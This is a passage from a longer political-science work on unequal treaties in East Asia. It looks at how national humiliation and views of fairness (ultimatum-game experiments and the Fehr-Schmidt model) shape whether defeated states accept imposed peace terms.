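Japan began to impose unequal terms on Korea long before it escaped those imposed on it. In 1875 a Japanese warship exchanged fire with Korean coastal forts, and early the next year Japan sent envoys with an armed escort to demand a treaty. *Revisiting the Origin of Modern Korea-Japan Relations*, an article on the incident and the treaty, warns that Japan's intentions are hard to establish because most of the surviving official documents cover only diplomatic procedure.

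The first article of the 1876 treaty between Japan and Korea, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Peace and Friendship*, declares that Korea has the same sovereign rights as Japan. Later articles required Korea to open two more ports, let any Japanese mariner survey its coast, and let Japanese officials try Japanese subjects accused of crimes against Koreans in the open ports. Korea got no such right over its subjects in Japan. Inoue Kaoru and Kuroda Kiyotaka signed for Japan. Inoue spent much of the 1880s trying to rid Japan of foreign consular courts, and Kuroda was prime minister when Ōkuma's treaty revision talks collapsed.

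A treaty of 1871 made China and Japan formally equal, with each allowed to try its own citizens in the other's ports. In 1872 Japan failed to get the privileges that Western powers had in China. The war of 1894–95 ended the formal equality. In the Treaty of Shimonoseki, China gave up its claims over Korea, ceded Taiwan, opened four more ports, let Japanese firms build factories in China and agreed to pay 200 million taels (a tael was about 37 grams of silver). HKinTexts' *Treaty between Japan and China* records that China's treaties with the European powers were to be the model for a new commercial treaty with Japan.

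Japan signed a commercial treaty with China in 1896. For the next three years, Japanese consuls tried Japanese subjects in China while British consuls tried British subjects in Japan. Japan had also gained the right to build factories in China, and most-favoured-nation clauses extended that right to every other treaty power.

Russia, Germany and France made Japan return the Liaodong Peninsula, another of its gains, in exchange for a further 30 million taels from China. In 1898 Russia itself took a lease on the southern end of the peninsula.

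### How China revised its treaties

In 1900 the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement that the Chinese court had come to support, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing, and troops from eight countries took the city. The Boxer Protocol of 1901 required China to pay 450 million taels over 39 years, and interest more than doubled the total. The protocol also let foreign troops guard the legations and the route to the sea, required China to demolish the forts at Dagu that had blocked that route, and barred it from importing arms for two years.

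Britain promised in 1902 to give up its consular courts once China had reformed its laws, the same condition that Japan had met. But the Qing dynasty fell in 1911–12, and rival generals soon divided the country. In 1926 a commission from the treaty powers examined Chinese courts and recommended further reforms before any change.

China first tried diplomacy, joining the Allies in the First World War partly to win a hearing at the peace conference. There it asked for control over its tariff and an end to consular courts. The conference declined to consider these requests and gave Japan Germany's prewar rights in Shandong province. On 4 May 1919, about 3,000 students marched in protest in Beijing, and strikes and a boycott of Japanese goods followed in other cities. The Chinese delegates refused to sign the Treaty of Versailles. Britain and the United States pressed Japan to settle, and it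 returned Shandong in 1922 at the conference that also produced the naval treaty.

Boycotts let China make the treaties less profitable despite its weak army. In May 1925 police under British command in Shanghai fired on demonstrators, and in June foreign troops killed more than 50 people in Canton. A strike and boycott against Hong Kong then lasted sixteen months. More than 200,000 workers left the colony, and its trade slumped. In January 1927, after crowds entered the British districts in Hankou and Jiujiang, Britain gave both back to China.

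China next regained the right to set its own tariffs. The Nationalist party reunited most of the country in 1928, and the United States recognised this right in July. Britain followed in December, and a new Chinese schedule with rates of up to 27.5 percent took effect in February 1929. Japan, which had spent about forty years trying to escape its own fixed tariff, held out until 1930 and made China keep low rates for some Japanese goods.

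Talks on consular courts were well advanced when Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, and China dropped its plan to end the courts unilaterally. Britain and the United States had less reason to hurry once China needed their support against Japan.

By 1942 Britain and the United States were fighting Japan alongside China. Britain announced on 10 October that it would give up its special rights, and China's treaties with both countries followed on 11 January 1943. British, American and Indian nationals would now face Chinese courts under Chinese law, according to *Rights in China*, a press report from the time held by Papers Past. The preamble of the *Treaty between the United States of America and the Republic of China* (GovInfo, 1943) describes the two countries as "equal and sovereign States".

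The China Project's *A long war won* (2023) calls this one of China's longest and hardest-fought battles, won without firing a shot. But by then Japan had occupied Shanghai and the other main treaty ports, so Britain and the United States were giving up rights they could not use. They were also competing with Japan, which on 9 January had promised the rival Chinese government it sponsored in Nanjing that it would return its concessions and end its consular courts. In May 1943 the American government obtained an agreement that its military courts would try American soldiers in China.

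In the same talks, China asked Britain to return the New Territories, the mainland area that made up about nine-tenths of Hong Kong's land. Britain had leased it for 99 years in 1898. Britain refused, and China signed anyway. After 1949 the Communist government could have taken the colony by force at almost any time, but it valued the trade. When the lease ended, Britain would lose the land that supplied much of the colony's water and housed a large share of its people. In 1984 it agreed to give up all of Hong Kong in 1997, including the island it had received in perpetuity.

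### Why Japan escaped earlier than China

| Term | Imposed | Ended | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consular courts in Japan | 1858 | 1899 | 41 | Legal reform, and access to the interior in exchange |
| Japan's fixed tariff | 1858 | 1911 | 53 | The 1894 treaty expired |
| Japanese consular courts in Korea | 1876 | 1910 | 34 | Japan annexed Korea |
| China's fixed tariff | 1842 | 1930 | 88 | Boycotts and reunification, then separate treaties |
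| British consular courts in China | 1843 | 1943 | 100 | Wartime alliance |
| British rule of Hong Kong Island | 1842 | 1997 | 155 | The New Territories lease expired |
| Russia's gain of the Pacific coast | 1860 | Still in force | 166 | |

Japan's rising strength only partly explains the timing of its success. Its military victories explain the tariff treaty of 1911 better than the treaty of 1894, in which Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan. Britain made that agreement nine days before the first battle of Japan's war with China, a war that many Western observers expected China to win, and Japan became Britain's ally only in 1902.

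In 1894 Japan only had to make the old terms more trouble to enforce than they were worth to Britain, which did not require being able to defeat it. Some Japanese politicians were calling for the government to repudiate the treaties, and Britain did not want to fight a country with a modern army over the right to try a few thousand foreigners. British diplomats already thought the system was cumbersome and did little for British trade as a whole. Russia's railway to the Pacific, begun in 1891, gave Britain another reason to want Japan's friendship.

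Japan could also offer foreign merchants access to its interior. The treaties of 1858 had confined them to a handful of ports, and Japan refused to lift this restriction until they accepted its courts. China could not make the same exchange because it had already opened its interior in the Treaties of Tianjin.

Britain also had much more at stake in China than in Japan. Merchants and officials feared that concessions to Japan would encourage China to demand the same. China's divided government could not carry out the legal reforms that the powers demanded. But the lack of reform cannot have been decisive, because Britain and the United States gave up their courts in China in 1943, during a war and an occupation, when the Chinese justice system was hardly better than in 1926.

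The British record in Japan also bears on whether a winner should offer better terms early or wait. In 1895 a missionary told Satow that it would have been much better to accept Japan's proposals of 1882, and Satow agreed. Japan had asked for more at each round of talks. By waiting, though, Britain kept its courts for seventeen more years and never had to fight for them, which is roughly what the bargaining model predicts if the winner gives way in time. But Cortazzi and colleagues conclude that treaty revision came too late, and after too much struggle, to leave much goodwill on either side.

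A study of peace duration would miss most of this history. Japan did not fight Britain or the United States for 77 years, from the attack on Shimonoseki in 1864 to its own attack on their territory in 1941, but it had overturned nearly all the treaty terms after 47 years. China and Britain fought again 14 years after the Treaty of Nanjing, mainly because Britain wanted more concessions.

Demands for revision did not help everyone. Korea was weaker than Japan and had no lasting protector, and Japan replaced the treaty of 1876 with a protectorate in 1905 and annexation in 1910. China regained control of its tariffs and courts, but it never recovered the land it lost to Russia. Chinese and Soviet soldiers fought over an island in the Ussuri River in 1969. But in agreements between 1991 and 2008, China accepted the 1860 border with small changes, even though it was growing fast and Russia had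 just lost its empire. By then millions of Russians lived on the land, and China cared more about a quiet northern border than about getting the land back.

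## National humiliation and the leaders who accept imposed terms

China accepted the loss of its Pacific coast to Russia, but Chinese schools still teach that foreign powers humiliated the country for a century. Bargaining theory mostly leaves out such memories. It predicts that a loser will reopen the terms once it could gain by doing so, but a humiliated loser might want to overturn them even when it had nothing to gain.

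### Anger, self-doubt and lost status

The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart developed the idea of national humiliation in *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020). According to *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022), a discussion of the book on the scholarly network H-Diplo, she defines humiliation as the emotional response to a loss of status that people think they did not deserve. National humiliation is the same response among people who identify with a state, when an international event damages the state's image. Humiliation differs from shame, in which people accept the blame, and from anger, because humiliated people also doubt themselves and feel powerless.

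Barnhart thinks two kinds of event humiliate states. A state can fail to do what others expected of it, for example by losing quickly to a weaker opponent or giving up part of its homeland. Or other states can refuse it the privileges it thinks its rank deserves. Treaties that impose lasting restrictions on a defeated power are especially humiliating.

Humiliation makes people angry and eager to act, but it also makes them doubt themselves and fear failing again. A humiliated state therefore waits until it has recovered and then acts where it is likely to succeed, often against a weaker country that had no part in its defeat. Barnhart expects great powers to react most strongly, because their treatment falls furthest short of what they expect.

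Her main example is France, which lost Alsace-Lorraine to Germany in 1871, was too weak to take it back, and seized Tunisia in 1881. France moved into the Congo the next year, after Britain had occupied Egypt without French participation. Blankenship (2016), in *Article Review 62*, accepts her evidence that French leaders expected little material benefit from these colonies. French voters disliked the Tunisian venture so much that they soon turned out Jules Ferry's government, which had ordered it.

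### What states do after a defeat

In *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017), Barnhart tested the theory on territorial changes between 1816 and 2000. She separated territory that states lost through force or threats from territory they gave up by agreement. She then recorded, for each pair of states in each year, whether one tried to take territory from the other by force or threat.

Barnhart's *Supplementary Material for Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* reports that states that had suffered a coerced loss in the previous twenty years made such an attempt in 0.68 percent of these dyad-years, compared with 0.21 percent for other states. Much of this gap comes from differences between states. When she compared each pair only with itself over time and added controls, a recent coerced loss raised the odds of an attempt by about 54 percent. Giving up territory voluntarily had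 no such effect. States that were about to lose territory had not already been unusually aggressive, which is evidence against the possibility that turbulent times caused both the loss and the later attempts.

Great powers attempted to gain territory 48 percent more often in the twenty years after a coerced loss than in the twenty years before it, but this comparison is based on ten cases. Among all states, the increase was 19 percent over 35 cases, which could easily be due to chance.

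The timing fits her theory better. Great powers took about twelve years on average to regain 95 percent of their earlier capabilities. Losses in the previous five years were associated with an estimated 33 percent increase in their attempts, which was not statistically significant, while losses over the previous twenty years were associated with an estimated 92 percent increase.

Of the 126 gains that great powers attempted after a coerced loss, 118 were at the expense of a third party. This is weaker evidence against revenge than it looks, because a great power has only one victor to take revenge on and many other countries it could attack. A great power that picked at random from twenty possible targets would choose the victor 5 percent of the time, and the victor was the target in 6 percent of these attempts.

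Some of the cases also apply the idea of humiliation too loosely. Barnhart's list pairs Britain's loss of Oregon to the United States in the 1840s with Britain's seizure of territory in Burma in 1852. Britain was expanding in Asia anyway, and few historians would trace the Burmese war to Oregon.

Barnhart (2021), in *The Consequences of Defeat*, looked beyond territorial disputes to disputes of all kinds. She found that recently defeated states started more of them, against both the victors and other countries, than states that had won, fought to a draw or not fought. In her book she puts the increase at 42 percent over the ten years after a defeat. The wish for revenge and the wish to rebuild a reputation both explained part of the increase, but not why defeated states singled out weaker countries that had not fought them. She attributes this to a need to restore status and confidence.

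Barnhart's critics doubt that humiliation causes states to expand. Joseph Parent observes in the H-Diplo discussion that late nineteenth-century imperialism looked much the same across the empires, though only one of them had lost the Franco-Prussian War. Kathleen Powers points out that Italy and Britain joined the race for African colonies without any recent humiliation. Barnhart answers that they feared future humiliation. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since it then predicts expansion by states that fear humiliation as well as by those that have suffered it.

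Blankenship adds that it is hard to predict what will humiliate a state. Britain objected to Germany taking a stretch of African coast, but after Germany colonised it, British ministers apologised for having slighted Germany. Blankenship also doubts that the theory explains why France waited ten years.

### Experiments on individuals

Experiments can test whether humiliation changes what people want because the researcher decides who is made to feel it. Barnhart had some Americans read a short account of a foreign-policy failure or an insult to the United States, while others read nothing. Those who read an account were more willing to support aggressive policies. Anger accounted for more of the change than humiliation did, so Parent and Deborah Larson, another reviewer, suspect that anger is the real cause. Barnhart replies that an apology can calm an angry state, but a humiliated state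 must also prove to itself that it can succeed. In her view, this explains why humiliated states choose weak targets.

Michael Masterson, who also took part in the discussion, objects that the accounts may have changed people's opinions in other ways, for instance by making the United States seem less safe. His own experiments, reported in *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences* (Masterson 2022), avoid this problem. Some participants wrote an essay meant to make them feel humiliated and others wrote a neutral one, and then they all made a decision unrelated to the essay.

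Participants in the survey version read about a crisis in which using force would be either very costly or not very costly to the United States. Those in the laboratory version chose whether to attack in a game played for cash, and lost money if they attacked when the cost was high. Masterson explains on the JOP Blog that humiliated participants were more willing to use force in both versions, mainly because high costs deterred them less.

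If humiliation makes the loser discount the cost of war, c in the loser's condition is smaller. In the earlier example, harsh terms leave the loser 10, a war would cost it 15, and its chance of winning starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.03 a year. If the humiliated loser counts only half of the cost, the terms last 2.5 years instead of 5. Generous terms that leave it 30 and do not humiliate it still last 11.7 years.

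Nobody knows how large the real reduction is, or whether a feeling that lasts for a laboratory session can persist through a decade of rearmament. Leaders may also talk about humiliation without feeling it. Barnhart treats such talk as mostly honest, while Parent warns that politicians gain from it because it justifies extreme measures. Masterson's results show that humiliation can influence people, but not that it influenced any particular government.

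### How dictated terms can humiliate and still last

The evidence that defeated states start more disputes seems to contradict Quackenbush and Venteicher's finding that imposed settlements are the most stable. This is partly because a study of pairs of states misses a loser's attacks on third parties. But that cannot be the full explanation, because Barnhart also finds more attacks on the victors.

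The two findings also count different things, the disputes one state starts and the disputes a pair of states has. Suppose that after a draw each state starts a dispute with the other in 3 percent of years, so the pair has a new dispute in about 6 percent. After dictated terms, the resentful loser starts one in 4 percent of years, but the satisfied winner does so in only 1 percent. The loser then starts a third more disputes than it would after a draw, but the pair has a new dispute in only about 5 percent of years. This adds a humiliated loser to Senese and Quackenbush's argument about deterrence. It depends on the winner being satisfied, and Britain was not satisfied in China.

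The studies also use different comparison groups. Barnhart compares defeated states with undefeated ones, without separating losers that accepted dictated terms from those that bargained or signed nothing. Quackenbush and Venteicher compare settlements, whether or not either side lost territory. So defeat might make states aggressive while dictated terms restrain them.

The severity of the terms probably matters too. In 1871 Germany took territory from France but did not choose its government, so France could rebuild an army and choose a target. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* finds that the losers that became less likely to fight were those whose victors had replaced their governments or ended their independence.

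A better test would follow losers beaten equally badly, some under dictated terms and some not, and record who started the next dispute and against whom. If humiliation is the main force, the losers under dictated terms should start more disputes, especially after they have had a decade to recover. If deterrence is the main force, they should start no more than the others. Researchers would still struggle to find badly beaten losers whose victors had bargained with them. Peterson and Quackenbush (2010), in *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal*, make the related complaint that earlier studies had rarely examined why some imposed settlements are more stable than others.

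Masterson suggests following individual politicians instead. Two ministers in the same cabinet have lived through the same defeat, so if the one who felt more humiliated also wanted more aggressive policies, differences between countries could not explain the link.

### Five people who accepted the terms

Dictated terms also need someone on the losing side to sign them and carry them out, and that person often pays for it.

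Matthias Erzberger, a politician from Germany's Catholic Centre Party, led the delegation that signed the armistice on 11 November 1918. The army's commanders had demanded an armistice six weeks earlier and were content to let a civilian sign it. In 1919 Erzberger persuaded many deputies to accept the Treaty of Versailles. That November Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who had commanded German forces, told a parliamentary committee that the army had been stabbed in the back. Nationalist newspapers attacked Erzberger for years, and in August 1921 two former naval officers shot him dead while he was walking in the Black Forest.

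Walther Rathenau, an industrialist who became foreign minister in 1922, had not signed the Treaty of Versailles, but he supported the policy of "fulfilment", which meant trying to pay reparations partly to prove that Germany could not. Members of the same secret right-wing organisation murdered him in June 1922. They hated him for being Jewish as well as for carrying out the treaty. The murder set off huge demonstrations in defence of the republic, and parliament passed a law to protect it.

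In Japan, Ii Naosuke headed the shogun's government when its officials signed the American treaty of 1858 without the emperor's consent. He thought refusing would bring war. He punished more than a hundred critics, and in March 1860 a band of samurai killed him outside Edo Castle. They opposed the treaty but also had other grievances, including his choice of the next shogun and his treatment of their lord. His successors tried to placate the court and eventually promised to expel the foreigners, naming a day in June 1863. They did not mean to enforce this, but the Chōshū domain acted on the promise and opened fire on foreign ships at Shimonoseki, which led to the Western attack of 1864.

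Li Hongzhang, China's leading statesman, negotiated the Treaty of Shimonoseki in 1895. Japan had already turned away two Chinese envoys, objecting to their credentials and wanting someone of his standing. During the talks a Japanese extremist shot him in the face, and the embarrassed Japanese government granted a truce it had been refusing. The Chinese court authorised him to sign, but officials and examination candidates in Beijing petitioned the emperor to reject the treaty, and Li lost his main posts. In 1900 the court needed him again to deal with the foreign armies in Beijing, and he signed the Boxer Protocol two months before he died.

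Michael Collins had organised the Irish guerrilla war against Britain. In December 1921 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, told the Irish delegates in London that they must sign the Anglo-Irish Treaty or face war within three days. Historians disagree about whether he meant it. The treaty made most of Ireland a self-governing dominion, but members of its parliament had to swear fidelity to the king, Britain kept three naval ports, and Northern Ireland could stay out. Collins argued that the treaty gave Ireland the freedom to achieve full freedom later.

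The Irish parliament approved the treaty by 64 votes to 57, and voters mostly backed parties that accepted it. The two wings of the independence movement then fought a civil war in which well over a thousand people died, including Collins, who was killed in an ambush in August 1922.

Collins turned out to be largely right. In 1931 Britain gave the dominions the power to repeal British laws that applied to them. Éamon de Valera, who had led the opposition to the treaty, took office in 1932 and used that power. He abolished the oath in 1933, removed the king from the constitution in 1936 and introduced a new constitution the next year. When he withheld payments that Irish farmers owed Britain for their land, Britain put duties on Irish goods but did not use force, and in 1938 it gave back the ports. Partition was the only major term that survived. Britain and Ireland have not fought since 1921,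 so the treaty counts as a success when measured by how long peace lasts, but that measure leaves out the civil war.

### Why rivals gain by disowning a treaty

Moderates who want to negotiate with a winner promise that it will bring better terms. If the winner then dictates the terms, the moderates have no concessions to show their public. Gustav Stresemann, who negotiated Locarno, was no more willing than Erzberger to fight the Allies, but he could point to foreign troops leaving Cologne.

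A leader who signs under duress can say that he had no choice, but the public never sees what would have happened if he had refused. Opponents can claim that the threat was a bluff or that a tougher negotiator would have got more, and nobody can prove them wrong. Because the treaty is already in force, they can denounce it without facing the war that rejecting it might have caused.

Politicians who denounce imposed terms often do so partly for show. The Japanese who wanted to expel the foreigners kept the treaties once they took power. In August 1924 nearly half of the Nationalist deputies in the Reichstag voted for a law that the Dawes Plan required, after their party had campaigned against the plan. The danger comes when a party that has won support by denouncing the terms means what it says, or cannot back down without losing its voters.

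A threat may also make its target more determined to resist. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, call this provocation and attribute it to the target's concern for its reputation and honour. They also consider whether some cases only look like provocation because states threaten the opponents who were already most determined.

Leaders know that defeat can ruin them, which affects the terms they will accept. Goemans (2000) compared the fates of leaders in democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which fall between the two and shut much of the population out of power. He found that only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose office and also be exiled, imprisoned or killed after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. Such a leader gains nothing by accepting moderately bad terms, so he fights on in the hope of a reversal and may end up with far worse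 terms.

In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans argue more generally that leaders concede more readily when the result matters less to their hold on office and when losing office is less dangerous. A winner that wants its terms kept therefore has a reason to protect the people who sign them.

Erzberger and Collins do not quite fit this theory, because neither signed terms for a war he had started and lost. *Peace at What Price?*, a book about wartime politics, examines why the public holds some leaders accountable for a war and not others. After the First World War, the German commanders who had lost the war shifted the blame to the civilians who ended it. The Allies avoided this in 1945 by having military leaders sign the surrenders. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel signed Germany's in Berlin, and General Umezu Yoshijirō signed for Japan's armed forces.

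### Humiliation as a political memory

Resentment can also grow long after terms are signed, if governments cultivate it. In the H-Diplo discussion, Masterson notes that the slogan "never forget national humiliation" became popular in China only in 1915, more than seventy years after the First Opium War. That year, Japan presented China with a list of demands and threatened war if it refused.

The Communist Party at first told this history mainly as its own victory over foreigners and landlords. After it crushed the protests of 1989, it put much more emphasis on China as a victim, through a patriotic education campaign in schools and museums. In this account, the "century of humiliation" runs from the First Opium War to the Communist victory of 1949, so the party gets credit for ending it.

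China's government invokes the century of humiliation over Taiwan and the disputed islands in the South and East China Seas, but it signed away its claim to the much larger territory that Russia took. Powers therefore suggests that humiliation may be one of several stories that could unite a nation behind an assertive policy. If so, today's policy would not depend on what happened in 1842.

However, a government may not be able to stop its public from feeling humiliated. Masterson (2024), in *Catching Fire*, analysed more than 1.6 billion posts on Chinese social media. When users wrote about national humiliation, their followers became more likely to do the same, and to write in favour of military force and holding firm in territorial disputes. Masterson concludes that countries on the other side of such disputes must either offer China more or threaten worse consequences than they would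 if emotion played no part.

### Defeated states that turned peaceful

In *The Aftermath of Defeats in War Between Revenge and Recovery*, Zabad (2019) distinguishes nations that accept a defeat and use it as a new beginning from nations that reject it. Barnhart's research offers little evidence about the first group. In *The Consequences of National Humiliation*, a favourable review of Barnhart's book, Saurette (2021) regrets that Barnhart studied only aggressive responses, so her work cannot show what makes a humiliated state calm down.

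Germany, Japan and Italy after 1945 are the usual examples of countries that accepted imposed terms, but they had new governments and strong allies. Denmark had neither when it lost Schleswig and Holstein to Prussia and Austria in 1864, along with about two-fifths of its people. Danes focused on farming, schools and cooperatives, and Denmark never fought to get the land back. It recovered northern Schleswig in 1920 through a vote that the Treaty of Versailles required. Denmark was a small country beside a growing Germany, so it had little choice, but it also did not attack anyone weaker.

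Some defeated states stay peaceful because defeat has weakened them. The Loop's *What Ukraine and Russia might look like after the war* draws on nineteenth-century Latin America, where defeated societies tended to lose faith in their wartime leaders and dismantle the states those leaders had built. A state weakened this way may comply with the terms for decades without having accepted them.

Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879. It still marks the loss every March, but it has not fought Chile again in more than 140 years. In 1932 it went to war with Paraguay, a smaller neighbour that had taken no part in the earlier war, partly to gain a river route to the Atlantic, but it lost.

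## Ultimatum experiments and whether states reject unfair terms

Masterson's experiments suggest that humiliated people focus less on what they could lose by fighting, but the experiments do not show how much people will give up to avoid terms they consider unfair. Economists have measured this since 1982 with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, both get the proposed shares. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing.

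### How people play the game

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first results from an ultimatum experiment. According to lecture slides by the economist Armin Falk, 21 pairs played for up to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 37 percent on average, and seven of them offered half. When the players repeated the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, and responders refused five of the 21 offers despite their experience with the game.

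Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent on average, and responders refused 16 percent of the offers. That rate is low mainly because most of the offers were good. When an offer would leave the responder with 20 to 30 percent or less, responders refuse about half the time, according to Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Politicians Bargain?*

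Proposers are generous partly because they fear refusal. In a variant called the dictator game, the other player has to take whatever the proposer gives. Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred such experiments in 2011 and found that proposers gave about 28 percent on average and that more than a third gave nothing.

People also disagree about which offers are unfair. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders' behavior varied by region, and that standard measures of national culture mostly did not explain why. Joseph Henrich's team ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and found larger differences. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 percent on average and refused almost nothing. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders sometimes refused offers of more than half the money, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Henrich (2004)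 links such variation to how people in each society deal with one another in everyday life. If people learn what is unfair this way, a winner can easily misjudge which terms its rival will find insulting.

Most of these experiments used small sums. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums of 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth many months of local wages. They designed it so that proposers made many low offers, because generous offers reveal little about what people will refuse. Responders refused the same share less often as the stakes rose, and at the highest stakes they refused almost no offers.

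A defeated country has far more at stake than any player in a laboratory, so this result suggests that losers will usually sign. But the villagers bore the losses from their own refusals, whereas most of the harm from a government's refusal of peace terms falls on its soldiers and citizens.

### Why a weak responder might accept almost anything

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explained refusals by assuming that people dislike having less than others. If the sum is 1 and the responder gets a share s below one half, the responder values the result at

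s − α(1 − 2s)

The gap between the two players is 1 − 2s, and α measures how much the responder minds being behind. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so there is no gap and the value is zero. The responder therefore refuses any share below

α / (1 + 2α)

If α is 0.5, this threshold is 0.25. An offer of 0.20 is worth 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.60 = −0.10 to such a responder, which is less than the zero they would get by rejecting it. The threshold rises with α but never goes above one half.

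When a state refuses terms, the result may be war, which rarely leaves both sides with nothing. Suppose a war would leave the proposer with 0.8 and the responder with 0.05. If α is still 0.5, war is worth 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.325 to the responder. Accepting a share s is worth 2s − 0.5, so the responder accepts any share above 0.0875, roughly a third of the threshold in the laboratory game.

The threshold falls because refusing no longer does much to narrow the gap. In the laboratory a refusal wipes out the proposer's lead, but here the proposer is still 0.75 ahead after the fight. If the offer is above 0.125, refusing widens the gap.

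More generally, if refusing leaves the responder with r and the proposer ahead by g, the threshold is (r + α(1 − g)) / (1 + 2α). The table applies this formula to four cases.

| What follows a refusal | Proposer is left with | Responder is left with | Threshold if α = 0 | Threshold if α = 0.5 | Threshold if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either, as in the laboratory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
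| A war the responder loses badly | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| A war the responder loses badly, but which also ruins the proposer | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| A war between equals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

A very weak state should therefore accept terms only slightly better than defeat, even if it cares a great deal about fairness. Increasing α from 0.5 to 2 raises its threshold only from 0.09 to 0.11. A weak state that could do terrible damage, for example with a few nuclear weapons, would hold out for much more, although it would gain no more from the war itself. Disarming a loser removes this ability and, with it, most of the effect of the loser's resentment on the terms it will accept.

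On 9 April 1940 Germany sent Denmark and Norway nearly identical demands to accept occupation. Denmark, which is flat and borders Germany, gave in within hours. Norway, which had mountains to retreat into and expected British help, fought for two months. The demands were about equally unfair, so the two countries probably responded differently because of what each could achieve by refusing.

Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014), in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, tested what happens when refusing hurts one side more. Students in Zurich divided work instead of money. Each pair had to do 300 simple additions if they agreed and 600 if they did not, and the researchers varied who had to do most of the extra work. In one version, a proposer could offer to do 30 additions and leave 270 to the responder. If the responder refused, the proposer had to do 270 and the responder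 330.

Proposers made the most selfish offers more often when the responder was weak. Across the three versions, responders accepted low offers unusually often. Players' donations to the Red Cross did not depend on their power, which suggests that power changed how they bargained but not how much they cared about others. This fits Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which α stays the same and only the consequences of refusing change. But the evidence comes from 98 games, and only about 6 percent of the invited students visited the website.

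The model also has known faults. Its threshold is a share of the total, so that share should be the same for 20 rupees as for 20,000, but Andersen and colleagues found that it is not. In their review of the research, Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude that a large majority of people care about more than their own payoff, but differ in how much they care and about what. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, found that subjects were keener to raise the group's total payoff, especially that of the worst off, than to narrow gaps. Subjects also withdrew goodwill from people who behaved unfairly.

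The intentions behind an offer matter too. In a 2003 experiment by Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, proposers chose between two ways of dividing 10 points. When the other choice was an equal split, 44 percent of responders refused an offer that left them 2 points. When the proposer had no other choice, only 18 percent refused the same offer. A winner that could easily have offered more may therefore meet more resistance than one with limited choices, even if the terms are identical.

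### From individuals to governments

Theories of international bargaining usually assume that governments are self-interested, and many scholars expect experienced negotiators to care less about fairness than students do. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) tested this on 102 people with an average of 21 years' experience, including former members of the US Congress, officials and corporate strategists. Each participant played for a share of a 100-dollar prize and stated the lowest offer they would accept.

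| Players | Average offer | Average minimum they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced policy and business elites | 43 dollars | 31 dollars |
| College students | 39 dollars | 25 dollars |
| Online workers | 43 dollars | 27 dollars |

The elites were thus more willing than the students to turn down a low offer. This is surprising because the elites were also more patient and better at thinking several moves ahead, and both traits were associated with lower demands. The elites' demands rose with years of experience. Ageing alone is unlikely to explain this, because online workers' demands rose only slightly with age, according to the study's *Supplementary Information Appendix*. Negotiators may learn to insist on a decent share, or those who don't insist may leave the profession.

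The prize was small for elites, and a lottery decided which one game would pay out. The researchers found no effect of income, but many elites did not report theirs. A senior official may apply a habit that works well over a career of repeated deals to a game where it costs at most 100 dollars. The study does not show that the same official would reject bad peace terms.

LeVeck and colleagues see the same behaviour in climate talks, where poorer countries have rejected agreements they considered unfair even though almost any agreement would have left them better off. But these governments can expect another conference the following year, so they may refuse in order to get a better offer. Neither a responder in the ultimatum game nor a defeated government with an enemy army at its border gets a second offer.

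Sheffer and colleagues had 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States play the ultimatum game with an imaginary 1,000 euros, dollars or francs. They offered 54 percent on average, more than citizens usually do, but would refuse offers below about 25 to 30 percent, much as other people would. The two studies differ on whether elites demand more than ordinary people, but neither found that they demand less.

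The politicians also asked more of opponents. They would accept 29 percent from a fellow politician in their own party but wanted 34 percent from one on the opposite side of politics. Citizens would accept 17 percent from supporters of their own party and wanted 28 percent from opponents. People may ask even more of a country that has just defeated them, though nobody has tested this with officials from former enemies.

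*Fair is Fair* (2015), by the political scientists Kertzer and Rathbun, combined a bargaining experiment with archival research on interwar diplomacy between Britain, France and Germany. It distinguished prosocial people, who care about the other side's result, from those who care only about their own. Prosocial players were less likely to exploit a strong bargaining position, which helps explain why some pairs reached agreement more easily than others. But they became selfish too when their partners were consistently selfish.

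This may explain why French policy towards Germany changed in the 1920s. Raymond Poincaré sent troops into the Ruhr in 1923, and Aristide Briand negotiated the Locarno treaty two years later, although France was about as strong relative to Germany as before. But France had also lost British and American support because of the occupation, so a purely self-interested government might have changed course as well.

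Cabinets decide as groups, and groups may be less bothered by unfairness than individuals. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv (1998) had teams of three students play the ultimatum game against other teams. The teams offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less, which is closer to what a self-interested player would do. If cabinets behave the same way, governments refuse unfair terms less often than experiments on individuals suggest.

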